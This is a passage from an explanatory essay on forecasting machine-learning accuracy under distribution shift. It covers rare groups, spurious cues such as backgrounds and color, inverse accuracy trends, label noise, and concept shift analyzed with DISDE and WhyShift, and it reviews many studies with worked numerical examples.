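A's true accuracy on British text could easily be 52% or 68%. This uncertainty has little effect on A's overall score in the old mix, where British sentences count for a tenth of the score. In the new office they count for half, so the standard error of the overall score rises from about 0.8 to 2.5 points.

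If only 1% of the test sentences were British, there would be ten of them and the standard error would be 15.5 points. At 0.1% there would be one. A would score either 0% or 100% on it, so the formula would give a standard error of zero, as if A's accuracy on British sentences were known exactly.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn about this failure in tests of language models. In their simulations, the usual formula's 95% ranges contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions. For small samples they recommend other methods, including a Bayesian one that starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After one correct answer, this method gives a 95% range of about 16% to 99%. With no British sentences, the range is 2.5% to 97.5%, which reflects only the starting assumption.

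The remedy is to collect cases from the rare group on purpose. About 600 British sentences would bring the standard error down to 2 points. If British text made up 0.1% of a random sample, the company would need to sample 600,000 sentences to find that many.

When there are many small groups, the lowest measured score is partly bad luck. Suppose a system is 80% accurate on each of 64 groups, and a tester has 25 items from each. The worst group's measured score will typically be about 60%. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) makes this point about worst-group accuracy, a popular measure of robustness, and suggests averaging the three worst groups' scores instead.

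Groups that are rare in the test data are often rare in the training data too, which tends to make the system worse at them. Kim and colleagues studied this with TabPFN, a model that makes predictions about table rows by comparing them with labeled ones. In simulated data with four groups, two of which supplied 90% of the labeled rows, its accuracy averaged about 66% across the groups but was about 31% on the worst.

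More training can improve a model's accuracy on rare groups. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) reports image classifiers whose accuracy on a minority lagged at first and then caught up. One network needed 291% more training to catch up when the minority was 1% of the data, and 114% more when it was 30%. A score for a rare group may therefore go out of date when developers train the system further, even if the system's score on common cases has settled.

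### Guessing a group's score from the overall score

A forecaster who lacks a separate score for the minority group might try to infer it from other models. If minority accuracy rose in a straight line with majority accuracy, a few well-tested models would be enough to estimate the line.

In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) looked for such a line in six image datasets. They trained 500 models on each dataset, one for each combination of five network designs, five learning rates, five batch sizes and four training lengths. The training data came mostly from one of two groups, and the shifted test data contained equal amounts of both.

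Three of the six datasets had a spurious correlation. In one, 88% of the cats were indoors and 88% of the dogs were outdoors. The other three had a rare group but no spurious correlation. One of these was a set of pictures of objects, of which 83% were product photographs and 17% were clip art.

The models fell close to a curve that Liang and colleagues call a "moon shape". In the datasets without a spurious correlation, the curve was slight and became straight on the probit scale, as expected from accuracy on the line. In the three datasets with a spurious correlation, it was pronounced and stayed curved on the probit scale. Along part of that curve, models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority, as with checkers A and B.

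To test whether the cue was responsible, Liang and colleagues varied its strength. Their models had to tell things that move by air (planes and birds) from things that move on land (cars and horses). Every training set had 5,000 pictures of each class, and included 6,000 vehicles and 4,000 animals in total. Only the pairing changed, for example by making more of the air pictures planes and more of the land pictures horses. The relation curved more as the pairing got stronger. This is good evidence that the cue matters and that unequal group sizes alone don't explain the curve. In another experiment, three groups of equal size also produced a curve.

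The paper's mathematical explanation is less convincing. Liang and colleagues show that the gap between the groups grows with the strength of the correlation and with the difference in the model's accuracy between classes. In the indoor and outdoor example, if there are equal numbers of cats and dogs, the gap is 0.76 times the difference between accuracy on cats and accuracy on dogs. But their proof assumes that, once the animal is known, the picture contains no information about whether it was taken indoors. This assumption excludes any use of the background, the behavior that most needs explaining.

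The curve also affects forecasts based on how often models agree. Agreement matched accuracy almost perfectly when there was no spurious correlation, but it was higher than accuracy when there was one, so the forecasts were too optimistic. Models that rely on the same background make the same mistakes, and the method treats this agreement as evidence of accuracy.

Choosing a model by its overall score is risky for similar reasons. Yang and colleagues compared rules for deciding when to stop training, using six datasets and no group labels. Stopping when overall accuracy was highest left accuracy on the worst group an average of 15.0 points below what the best stopping time would have achieved. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, the gap was 30.9 points. Stopping when accuracy on the worst class was highest reduced the average gap to 1.8 points. A class is one of the possible answers, such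 as "ill" or "healthy", so this rule needs only the right answers, not group labels.

### Groups that nobody has labeled

Often nobody has recorded which group each case belongs to, or even knows which groups matter. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of COVID-19, where the medically important groups of patients changed with new variants, vaccination and earlier infections. A hospital could not have reported its model's accuracy on vaccinated patients before vaccination began.

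Methods that forecast accuracy without using the right answers did poorly on the worst groups in Yu and colleagues' comparison. None of the ten methods was effective on CelebA, a set of portraits in which models must recognize blond hair. Most blond people in the training pictures are women, and the models tend to label blond men "not blond" with high confidence, so ATC misses these errors.

Yu and colleagues then tried the methods on groups without a strong misleading cue, the seven kinds of object in a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The rank correlation between ATC's estimates and the models' true accuracy was between 0.74 and 0.88 for every kind of object. The main obstacle therefore seems to be the misleading cue, and accuracy on a group without one may be fairly easy to forecast.

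Other researchers try to raise the worst group's score without knowing which group it is. Kim and colleagues sort training cases into likely groups by how similarly TabPFN represents them, then adjust 0.016% of the model's parameters to reduce error on the worst of these groups. For a typical minority case in their simulation, this raised the share of TabPFN's attention on labeled rows from the same group from 23% to 56%. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) instead combines many simple classifiers, each trained to rely on different features.

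Gourabathina and colleagues give extra weight to cases where the model assigned a low probability to the right answer, and learn a small correction from them. This raised worst-group accuracy from 72.1% to 78.2% on a set of intensive-care records, but by only 0.9 points on a registry of heart patients. They also point out that many methods said to work without group labels still use them to choose settings. When the labels were unavailable, two such methods did much worse than ordinary training on the heart data. *ProME* (2026) also trains without group labels but uses them to select the final model.

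Optimizing for a list of known groups can harm a group left off the list. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that any set of groups includes at least one whose omission has one of two results. Either ordinary training already serves the listed groups as well as possible, or some solution that is best for them serves the omitted group worse than ordinary training does. The proof shows only that such a group exists, so omitting many of the other groups may do them no harm.

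A forecaster can't use any of these methods to predict how the system will score on a hidden group. The methods can still make forecasting easier, because narrowing the gap in scores between groups limits how much a change in the mix can alter the overall score.

### Groups missing from the record

If a group never appeared in the test data, the formula has no value for its accuracy. Reweighting can't supply one, because there are no cases from that group to give more weight to.

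The overall score may still be predictable if the new group is small. Suppose 95% of the text in an office has the old mix of American and British English, and 5% is in a variety that nobody has tested checker A on. A's overall score will be between 86.9%, if it gets all of the new text wrong, and 91.9%, if it gets all of it right. That range is a usable forecast for the office as a whole, but it doesn't show how accurate A will be for the people who write in the new variety. If half the text were new, the range would be 45.8% to 95.8%.

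To narrow that range, we need some reason to think the new group resembles the old ones. In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) used ImageNet to build tests for this situation. A model might learn "dog" from some breeds and then have to recognize others. Liang and colleagues note that earlier work found straight-line trends on such shifts, so older models' scores on the unseen breeds can help forecast a new model's.

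Making a system better at groups missing from its training data is harder. Yang and colleagues found that balancing the data helped a great deal with spurious correlations and rare classes, but slightly lowered worst-group accuracy when the test groups were absent from training. Balancing can give a rare group more influence, but it can't do this for a group with no training examples.

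## Cues that weaken or reverse

Photographs usually show cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier can therefore score well in training by using the ground as a cue, then fail badly on photographs of cows in deserts. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) calls such a change a correlation shift, because the link between a cue and the answer has changed. In a diversity shift, the new inputs instead lie outside the support of the training data.

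A cue also divides the data into groups. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) defines the majority group as the cases where the cue points to the right answer and the minority group as the cases where it points to the wrong one. When the cue weakens, the minority group's share grows, so a forecaster who knows the cue can reweight the old group scores, as with any other change in the mix of cases. But often nobody knows the cue, and then two classifiers can score the same on familiar pictures and very differently on new ones. Proxy goals cause the same problem for agents.

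### Why models use the cue

Models rely on backgrounds even when an animal's shape is enough to identify it, so a lack of information in the proper features doesn't fully explain why models use such cues. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, traced this reliance to two kinds of imbalance in the training data, a geometric skew and a statistical skew.

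Geometric skew affects a max-margin classifier, which is the linear classifier with the smallest weights that give every training example a score (the weighted total) of at least 1 on the correct side. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that separating more examples takes larger weights, and they suspect this is because larger datasets contain more odd cases.

Suppose the training set has 9,000 animals on their usual ground and 1,000 on the other kind. A classifier that ignores the ground needs shape weights large enough to separate all 10,000. A classifier that also gives the ground some weight can use it to separate most of the 9,000, so its shape weights only have to be large enough for the other 1,000. The second solution has smaller weights overall, so the max-margin classifier uses the ground.

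Let r be the size of the shape weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the size needed for everything. If the ground is coded as +1 or −1, its weight v satisfies:

1 − 2√r ≤ v ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.04, v is at least 0.6. Swapping the ground then lowers an animal's score by at least 1.2, so the classifier misclassifies every animal that had a score of exactly 1. If the groups are nearly equal in size, so that r is 0.9, v is at most 0.11 and swapping the ground does little harm.

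The statistical skew comes from gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights in many small steps. At the start, every example pulls on the weights about equally. If the cue matches the answer in a share q of the examples, the net pull on the cue's weight is proportional to q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, which is 0.8 when q is 90% and zero when q is 50%. The pulls weaken as the model improves, so the weight the cue gained early on takes a very long time to remove. Even on data where the max-margin classifier would ignore the cue, the cue's influence relative to that of the proper features shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Increasing t from 1,000 to 1,000,000 only halves that relative influence.

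To isolate the effect of frequency, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each training picture, one with a cue that matched the class and one with a cue that did not. They repeated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Repeats add no new points to separate, so they create no geometric skew. On both handwritten digits and small photographs, neural networks trained on the unbalanced set were still more vulnerable to changes in the cue than networks trained on the balanced one. This is good evidence that frequency alone matters in real networks, although the theorems cover only linear classifiers on deliberately easy tasks.

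The cue may also be something that no person would notice. In another experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues, most training pictures of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and a few had a greenish one, with no link between tint and animal. When all the test pictures were greenish, a ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 20%. They traced the drop to a correlation between the animal and a component of the difference between two color channels.

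### Shape and color

A small example shows how a weakening cue affects forecasts. A model must sort pictures into two classes. The shape in the picture matches the right answer 75% of the time, in training and ever after. The color matches it 90% of the time in training and a fraction p of the time later. The model follows the color with probability w and the shape otherwise. Its accuracies are:

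training accuracy = 0.90w + 0.75(1 − w) = 0.75 + 0.15w

later accuracy = pw + 0.75(1 − w) = 0.75 − (0.75 − p)w

Now take many models that differ only in w and plot later accuracy against training accuracy. Each extra unit of w adds 0.15 to the training accuracy and p − 0.75 to the later accuracy, so the points lie on a line with slope:

(p − 0.75) / 0.15

The table gives this slope for several values of p. It also gives the later accuracy of two models, one that mostly follows shape (w = 0.2, 78% accuracy in training) and one that mostly follows color (w = 0.8, 87% accuracy in training).

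| How often color is right later (p) | Slope | Mostly shape | Mostly color |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 78% | 87% |
| 85% | 0.67 | 77% | 83% |
| 75% | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 70% | −0.33 | 74% | 71% |
| 50% | −1.67 | 70% | 55% |
| 10% | −4.33 | 62% | 23% |

The slope turns negative as soon as color becomes less reliable than shape. At p = 70%, the models that did best in training do worst, even though color still predicts the right answer most of the time. The correlation between color and the right answer doesn't reverse until p falls below 50%.

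Following color instead of shape only makes a difference when the two disagree. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 30% of the training pictures, and color is right in 75% of those disagreements. A model optimized only for training accuracy should therefore always follow color. At p = 70%, color is right in only 44% of the disagreements, so following it instead of shape lowers accuracy.

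The example is modeled on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. *OoD Bench* (2022) describes color and label in this set as strongly correlated, with the correlation flipping between environments. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) reports a similar trade-off with more realistic pictures, in which a model had to detect objects such as trucks. When the link between color and category in the training pictures rose from 0.75 to 0.9, accuracy on trucks went up by 4.2%, but the truck score on test pictures without the color bias fell by 21%.

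### Do cues fail often enough to matter?

Accuracy on the line, the upward trend that Miller and colleagues found on many datasets, has led many researchers to conclude that harmful cues are rare in practice. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the trend instead reflects a problem with the datasets. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on a cue, and show that the trend disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one such condition, that the cue must reverse in the new data or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise. Most of the leading datasets that Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues checked still showed the trend,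 so they call these datasets "misspecified" for testing robustness to spurious cues.

The shape-and-color example supports part of this argument. At p = 85%, the line slopes upward even though the higher-scoring of the two models in the table gets most of its answers from color. An upward line therefore shows only that the cue still works better than the alternative, not that models ignore the cue.

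Whether such a dataset is misspecified depends on its use. Testing whether a model relies on a cue requires a dataset where the cue fails. But to forecast the average score at the next hospital, people need a dataset that reflects how hospitals actually differ, and if cues rarely fail between hospitals, the upward line is the right one to extrapolate. We can't tell from the audit how often cues fail in the world, because it covers only datasets that researchers chose to build.

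A cue can also stay reliable under shift even if it doesn't cause the outcome. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examines Nastl and Hardt's finding that models using every available feature did better in new conditions than models restricted to causes of the outcome. In three of the datasets, many of the non-causal features had kept nearly the same relation to the outcome, which would explain why they helped. When Machlanski and colleagues simulated data, the model with all the features did better if this relation stayed the same, but the model with only the causal feature did better if it reversed. They also point out that symptoms are useful for predicting an illness even though they don't cause it.

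Some cues, however, are bound to fail once the system is in use. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to look for the tube. Such a model is most needed for undiagnosed patients, who have no tube. A forecaster could have predicted this failure by asking why the tubes were in the X-rays, without statistics on how often cues fail.

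### Downward trends hidden inside upward ones

An average over a whole dataset can slope upward even if the trend is downward for most of its pictures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such cases with a method called OODSelect:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the familiar data. Record each model's accuracy there and which of the new examples it gets right.
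2. Give each new example a weight between 0 and 1. Adjust the weights step by step to make the correlation between familiar accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples as low as possible, while holding the size of the selection near a chosen number.
3. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the selection.

They counted a correlation below −0.3 as a downward trend. The table shows the largest selection that met this standard in each dataset.

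| Dataset | New examples | Largest selection with a downward trend | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (objects) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (photographs to sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

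For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the full set and −0.60 over the selected 55,000. The overall correlation is positive because the upward trend on the other 16,433 images is so steep. The selection is about 3.3 times larger than the rest, so for every point of accuracy that better models lose on the selection, they must gain more than 3.3 points on the rest. A hospital that extrapolated from the overall trend would choose a model that did worse on most of its patients' X-rays, and the gains on the remainder would hide this.

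The obvious objection is that Salaudeen and colleagues chose these subsets to show the effect. Any set of tens of thousands of pictures will include some that better models happen to get wrong, and a search will find them.

Random subsets of the same sizes kept the strong upward trend, so small samples alone don't produce the reversal. Subsets of the pictures that models most often got wrong had correlations near zero, so difficulty or wrong labels don't explain it either. The downward trend also held for models left out of the selection, though it was weaker when they came from different families of network design. Rank correlations, which a few extreme models can't distort much, gave similar results.

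The most convincing check is that the trend held in the left-out models, since it should have vanished there if the search had only exploited chance errors in one set of models. These checks split the models but not the X-rays, so they show that new models trained on the same data would do badly on the same 55,000 X-rays in the same way. They don't show whether the trend would hold for new patients. The best test of that would be to describe the subset in words and collect new X-rays that fit the description.

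Salaudeen and colleagues could only partly describe what the selected images had in common. "Pleural Other", a label for conditions of the membrane around the lungs, applied to 68% of one selection of X-rays and 61% of the full set. X-rays with no medical finding made up 39% of the selection and 38% of the full set, so the selection was not simply one of the two classes. For ordinary photographs, they used vision and language models to describe what the selected pictures shared, but the results were inconsistent. Selecting the pictures least like the training data, as measured by CLIP's internal features, usually gave an upward trend, so looking for unusual pictures is not enough to find inverse trends.

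The low figure for PACS shows that the method doesn't produce a large downward trend on every dataset. The trend was small even though there were more models for PACS (2,804) than for the X-rays (1,800).

These results may not carry over to general-purpose systems. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models on the same subsets without training them on the familiar data, the correlations were between 0.62 and 1.00. They warn against reading this as robustness, since both sets of pictures may have been new to these models, or both may have been in their training data. Still, the finding suggests that an inverse trend depends on the particular combination of training data and test pictures, so a list of "bad" pictures for one kind of model may not help much with another.

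### Inverse trends without a search

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found inverse trends over whole test sets in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They studied Camelyon17, the tumor dataset on which Miller and colleagues had found no clear line. They took ten networks pretrained from different random starting points and retrained the last layer of each with ten random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. Within almost every network's set of models, those that scored higher at the familiar hospitals scored lower at the new one.

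The models differed little in accuracy on familiar data, so Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 models with a penalty for relying on the same features as one another, which produced a much wider range of accuracy. In some cases, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with accuracy on familiar data and then fell. This suggests that continuing to improve a model on familiar data will eventually make it worse elsewhere.

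Inverse trends also appeared, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets. The trade-off was clear on Waterbirds and on a dataset of research papers whose test papers come from a different period than its training papers.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed these trends because of the models they included. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one plot, the downward trends turned into a vertical line, because nearly all the models had the same accuracy on familiar data and differed only in accuracy at the new hospital. Studies that keep only the models with the best scores on familiar data can miss the trends for the same reason.

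This argument also limits what Teney and colleagues' results show. Developers normally choose the model with the best score on familiar data, and few would train 24 models to disagree with each other. Among released models, the visible pattern may well be the vertical line, where accuracy on familiar data predicts little about accuracy under shift. Teney and colleagues claim only that nobody can rule out inverse trends in advance for a new task, not that they know how common such trends are.

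They suggest that the pattern depends on the size of the shift. Small shifts give an upward line, larger ones no clear trend or a downward line, and extreme ones a flat line where every model fails. They call this ordering informal, and the shape-and-color example is one reason to treat it with caution. The slope there depends on how reliable the cue is compared with the alternative, which a measure of how different the pictures look would not capture.

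### Wrong labels and memorization

Wrong labels in the training data can turn a positive correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data into a negative one. Sanyal and colleagues trained networks on Colored MNIST until they made no errors on the training set, then tested them on digits with correct labels and a weaker link between color and label. Networks that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on the new digits when few training labels were wrong, but less accurate on them when many were.

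They repeated the test with more than 400 models on satellite photographs in which the region was a cue to the object shown. Three conditions gave different results:

- With correct labels, the trend was upward.
- With labels corrupted at a rate of 50%, and models that fitted every one of them, the trend was downward.
- With the same corrupted labels, and models that did not fit all of them because training stopped early, the network was small or a penalty restrained it, the trend was upward but weaker.

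Both the wrong labels and the memorization were thus needed. Sanyal and colleagues also report evidence that the spurious cue was necessary.

Part of the explanation may be the same as in the shape-and-color example. If shape determines the true label and a quarter of the labels are changed at random, shape matches the recorded label only 75% of the time. A color correlated with the recorded label can then predict it better than shape does in training. But this doesn't explain why early stopping helps.

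For that, Sanyal and colleagues look at features that have nothing to do with the answer. A model can't fit a wrongly labeled picture from its proper features, so it has to use irrelevant ones. Each adds a little sensitivity to things that may change. Their theorem for linear classifiers says that if k irrelevant features have weights between τ and M, and the shift pushes against them with average strength γ and random spread σ, the chance that a correctly classified positive case becomes an error is at least:

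1 − exp(−k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²))

C is the highest score the classifier gives to any positive case, and the bound requires C to be no more than kτγ, where k is the number of irrelevant features. Suppose C is 10 and the quantities other than k are all 1. The chance of an error is then at least 15% with 12 irrelevant features and at least 92% with 20. Many sensitivities that each have little effect can therefore combine to make failure nearly certain.

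Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help, because at a fixed rate of wrong labels, a larger dataset has more of them to memorize. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations with linear models, more data always raised accuracy on the familiar distribution but lowered it on the new one when some labels were wrong. In those cases, a forecaster extrapolating from the familiar results would have wrongly predicted that accuracy on the new distribution would rise too.

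### Conditions in which the cue varies

A record from several environments is more useful if the cue behaves differently in each. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) gives an example from Colored MNIST. The standard version has two environments where color correlates with the label (+90% and +80%) and one where the correlation is reversed (−90%). Ordinary methods did well in the first two and poorly in the third. Adding a +70% environment left a large gap between the worst and the typical result, while adding a −80% environment instead made the gap much smaller.

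Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze this mathematically in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, using γ (unrelated to the γ in the theorem above) to measure how differently the environments affect the cue. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not be enough to tell the stable feature from the cue. If the environments vary the cues in enough different ways, the amount of data needed in one well-behaved class of problems is proportional to 1/γ², so doubling γ cuts it to a quarter. A few varied environments can therefore help more than many similar ones.

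Even then, finding the stable feature may take too long. Zhou and colleagues construct problems where an exhaustive search would find it from a reasonable amount of data, but no fast method would if a related search problem is as hard as they assume. These are worst cases, but they show that when a training method fails to discard a cue, the data may still have contained the information needed to do so.

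### Forecasting with a known cue

Once someone has identified the cue, even a complete reversal can be easy to forecast by reweighting. Take the model that follows color with probability 0.8. On pictures where the color matches the right answer, it is right 95% of the time, and on pictures where the color is misleading, 15% of the time. A tester can measure both rates on familiar data, because color is misleading in 10% of it. The forecast is:

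new accuracy = p × 95% + (1 − p) × 15%

For p = 10%, this gives 23%, the figure in the table. With 1,000 test pictures, about 100 have a misleading color, and the standard error of the forecast is about 3.2 points.

The model's conduct doesn't change at all, since it still follows color in 80% of the cases where shape and color disagree.

If p is unknown, the same two rates give a range of possible scores. The color-following model will score between 15% and 95%, a range too wide to be a useful forecast. For the model that follows color with probability 0.2, the range is 60% to 80%. A developer who can't predict how a cue will change can still choose the model whose performance depends on it less.

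These forecasts need examples in which the cue misleads. If every collapsed lung in the test set comes with a chest tube, the tester has to find X-rays from before treatment or edit the tubes out. The cue must also keep the form it had in the earlier data. In one of Nagarajan and colleagues' experiments, every training picture, whatever its class, had a faint line in one color channel. Making the line brighter in the test pictures cut a ResNet's accuracy by at least 27%. Reweighting the old results could not have predicted this drop, because none of the old pictures had a bright line.

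A tester may even be able to estimate p without any labels. If shape and color err independently, they agree on a fraction 0.25 + 0.5p of the pictures, which is 70% in training and 30% if p falls to 10%. So if shape and color agree on only 300 of a thousand unlabeled pictures, the tester can infer that color has reversed and forecast a score of 23%. But this inference assumes that shape is still right 75% of the time. The two cues would also agree on 30% of the pictures if color were still right 90% of the time and shape had dropped to 25%. The model would then score 77%, and the tester could not distinguish the two cases from the unlabeled pictures alone.

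## Changes in what counts as the right answer

In the shape-and-color example, unlabeled pictures couldn't show which of the two cues had stopped working. Concept shift makes this problem general, because the right answers can change while the inputs look the same. When that happens, neither the inputs nor the system's outputs contain any sign of the change.

### New rules and unrecorded causes

Concept shift usually has one of two sources. The first is a change in the rule that determines the right answer. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) gives the example of US food stamps. Eligibility rules differ by state, so the same household may qualify in one state but not in another. The rule could also be a medical definition or a company's standard for how its chatbot should behave.

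Suppose a model decides which households qualify for aid, and the state raises the income limit from $2,000 to $2,200 a month. The model will go on rejecting a household that earns $2,100, as anyone who has watched it would expect. Let r be the share of cases whose right answer flips, and a the model's old accuracy on those cases. Its right answers there become wrong and its wrong ones become right, so:

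new accuracy = old accuracy + r(1 − 2a)

If 6% of households earn between the old and new income limits, and the model was right about 95% of them, its overall accuracy falls by 5.4 points, because the new rule reverses the right answer for these households and the model is now right about only 5% of them. A forecaster who has read the new rule can calculate this drop from old test results.

The second source is a cause of the outcome that the data leave out. Call it U. The chance of each answer for a given input is an average over the values of U:

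P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, u) P(u | X)

P(Y | X) can change because U becomes more or less common, even if P(Y | X, u) is the same everywhere. Suppose that, among people whose recorded details are identical, 70% of those with a degree and 40% of those without one have a job in both states. If 20% of the group have degrees in West Virginia and 50% do in Maryland, then 46% have jobs in West Virginia and 55% in Maryland. A model trained in West Virginia will predict "no job" for the whole group, which will be right 54% of the time there and 45% of the time in Maryland.

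If the data included education, the model could answer "job" for people with degrees and "no job" for the rest. It would then be right 62% of the time in West Virginia and 65% in Maryland. The concept shift would become a change in the mix of these two groups, which a forecaster can handle by reweighting.

Cai and colleagues similarly produced their nine-point drop in accuracy from West Virginia to Maryland by deliberately leaving education out of the data. When they put it back and retrained on West Virginia data alone, accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%. They knew which variable to restore because they had removed it.

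### Dividing a drop in accuracy

Cai and colleagues' method for splitting a drop into parts is called DISDE, short for DIstribution Shift DEcomposition. It estimates the three-part sum given earlier, in which the middle term is concept shift. With equal numbers of cases from the old and new conditions, it works like this:

1. Train a classifier to guess, from the inputs alone, whether a case is old or new.
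2. Weight each old case by the classifier's probability that it is new, and each new case by the probability that it is old. Cases that could have come from either place now count the most, and the two weighted samples have about the same mix of inputs.
3. Compare the model's error on the two weighted samples. Their inputs match, so the difference is due to concept shift.
4. Attribute the rest of the drop to covariate shift.

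Suppose a model's error is 20% on old cases and 30% on new ones, and the weighted errors are 22% and 28%. Concept shift then accounts for the 6-point difference between the weighted errors, and covariate shift accounts for the other 4 points of the 10-point increase.

How much of a performance drop comes from covariate shift and how much from concept shift affects what a developer should do. In another test, Cai and colleagues trained an employment model on data with too many people aged 25 or under, and DISDE correctly attributed most of the drop to covariate shift. Reweighting the existing data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. Reweighting would not fix a large concept shift, because the old data contain the old answers.

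DISDE needs right answers from the new conditions, so it can explain a drop in performance but not forecast one. Its result also depends on how the inputs are described. Cai and colleagues applied it to the internal features of two networks that classify satellite photographs. For the first, which was trained ordinarily, most of the drop came from changes in how often the features occurred. The second had learned features that make old and new photographs hard to tell apart, and most of its drop came from concept shift. It did no better on the new photographs than the first, so hiding the change in the inputs had only moved the error to another term.

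### How often concept shift is to blame

Liu and colleagues used DISDE in WhyShift, a large study of tabular data. They trained models on three US census datasets to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000, has moved house in the past year or has public health insurance, and on two traffic datasets to predict whether a road accident is severe or a taxi ride lasts over 30 minutes. They compared 22 training methods in more than 86,000 configurations, mostly training in one state or city and testing in another.

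The seven main settings contain 169 pairs of old and new conditions. Among the pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, concept shift accounted for over half of the drop in 87.2% of pairs and over 60% of it in 70.2%. The main text says all 169 pairs had such a drop, but the appendix gives 169 as the total before filtering by the size of the drop. The percentages would fit 41 and 33 out of 47 pairs. The paper's introduction gives 80% instead of 87.2%, so the exact figure is doubtful, but concept shift is the main cause by either figure.

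The dominant type of shift differed between tasks. For income, 69 pairs of states had drops above 5 points, and concept shift dominated in 67 of them. For insurance, models trained on 2010 data were tested on later years in the same state, and covariate shift dominated in all four drops above 5 points. For road accidents, the result depended on the training state. Concept shift dominated in all seven drops above 5 points for models trained on Texas data, while covariate shift dominated in five of seven for models trained on Florida data.

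These figures describe large drops, so they don't show how often moving a model to a new place causes concept shift. They also may not apply to pictures and text, where Liu and colleagues expect concept shift to be rarer because a photograph usually contains most of what a person needs to label it, while a row of census data leaves out much of the relevant information.

### Whether accuracy stays on the line

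Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model's accuracy in the old conditions predicts its accuracy in the new ones. For each pair they plotted 22 methods, with 200 configurations of each, and fitted a line. The table gives the fits next to the results of DISDE, which they ran on the best XGBoost model (XGBoost combines many decision trees). The South Dakota row comes from an earlier version of their paper.

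| Task and change | Drop in points | Share due to concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |
| Insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
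| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Taxi rides, New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |

The line fits best in the two cases where covariate shift dominates. This is thin evidence, because there are only two such cases and Liu and colleagues created one artificially by changing the mix of ages. In the other six cases, the fit doesn't steadily worsen as the share of concept shift rises. It is worst at 60% and best at 100%.

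Two models with the same score can perform very differently after the right answers change. Suppose a task has two possible answers, and the right one flips in 20% of cases. Model A used to be right in all of those cases and 80% of the rest. Model B was right in 60% of those cases and 90% of the rest. Both scored 84% before the change, but A now scores 64% and B scores 80%. Their old overall scores could not have been used to predict this difference, because it depends on how accurate each model was on the cases that flipped.

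Now suppose every model had been right in 90% of the flipped cases. Each would lose 16 points, and the new scores would lie on a perfect line even though the whole drop came from concept shift. So how well a line fits many models depends on whether they differ on the cases whose answers changed, not on the share of one model's drop that is due to concept shift. Perhaps the models differed less on those cases for taxi rides than for accidents, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

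### Why another study found a line

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) seems to contradict WhyShift. It compares 19 types of model on 15 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Accuracy in the old conditions correlated with accuracy in the new ones at 0.81 (an R² of about 0.66). *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the relationship also holds for nine newer models pretrained to work on many different tables.

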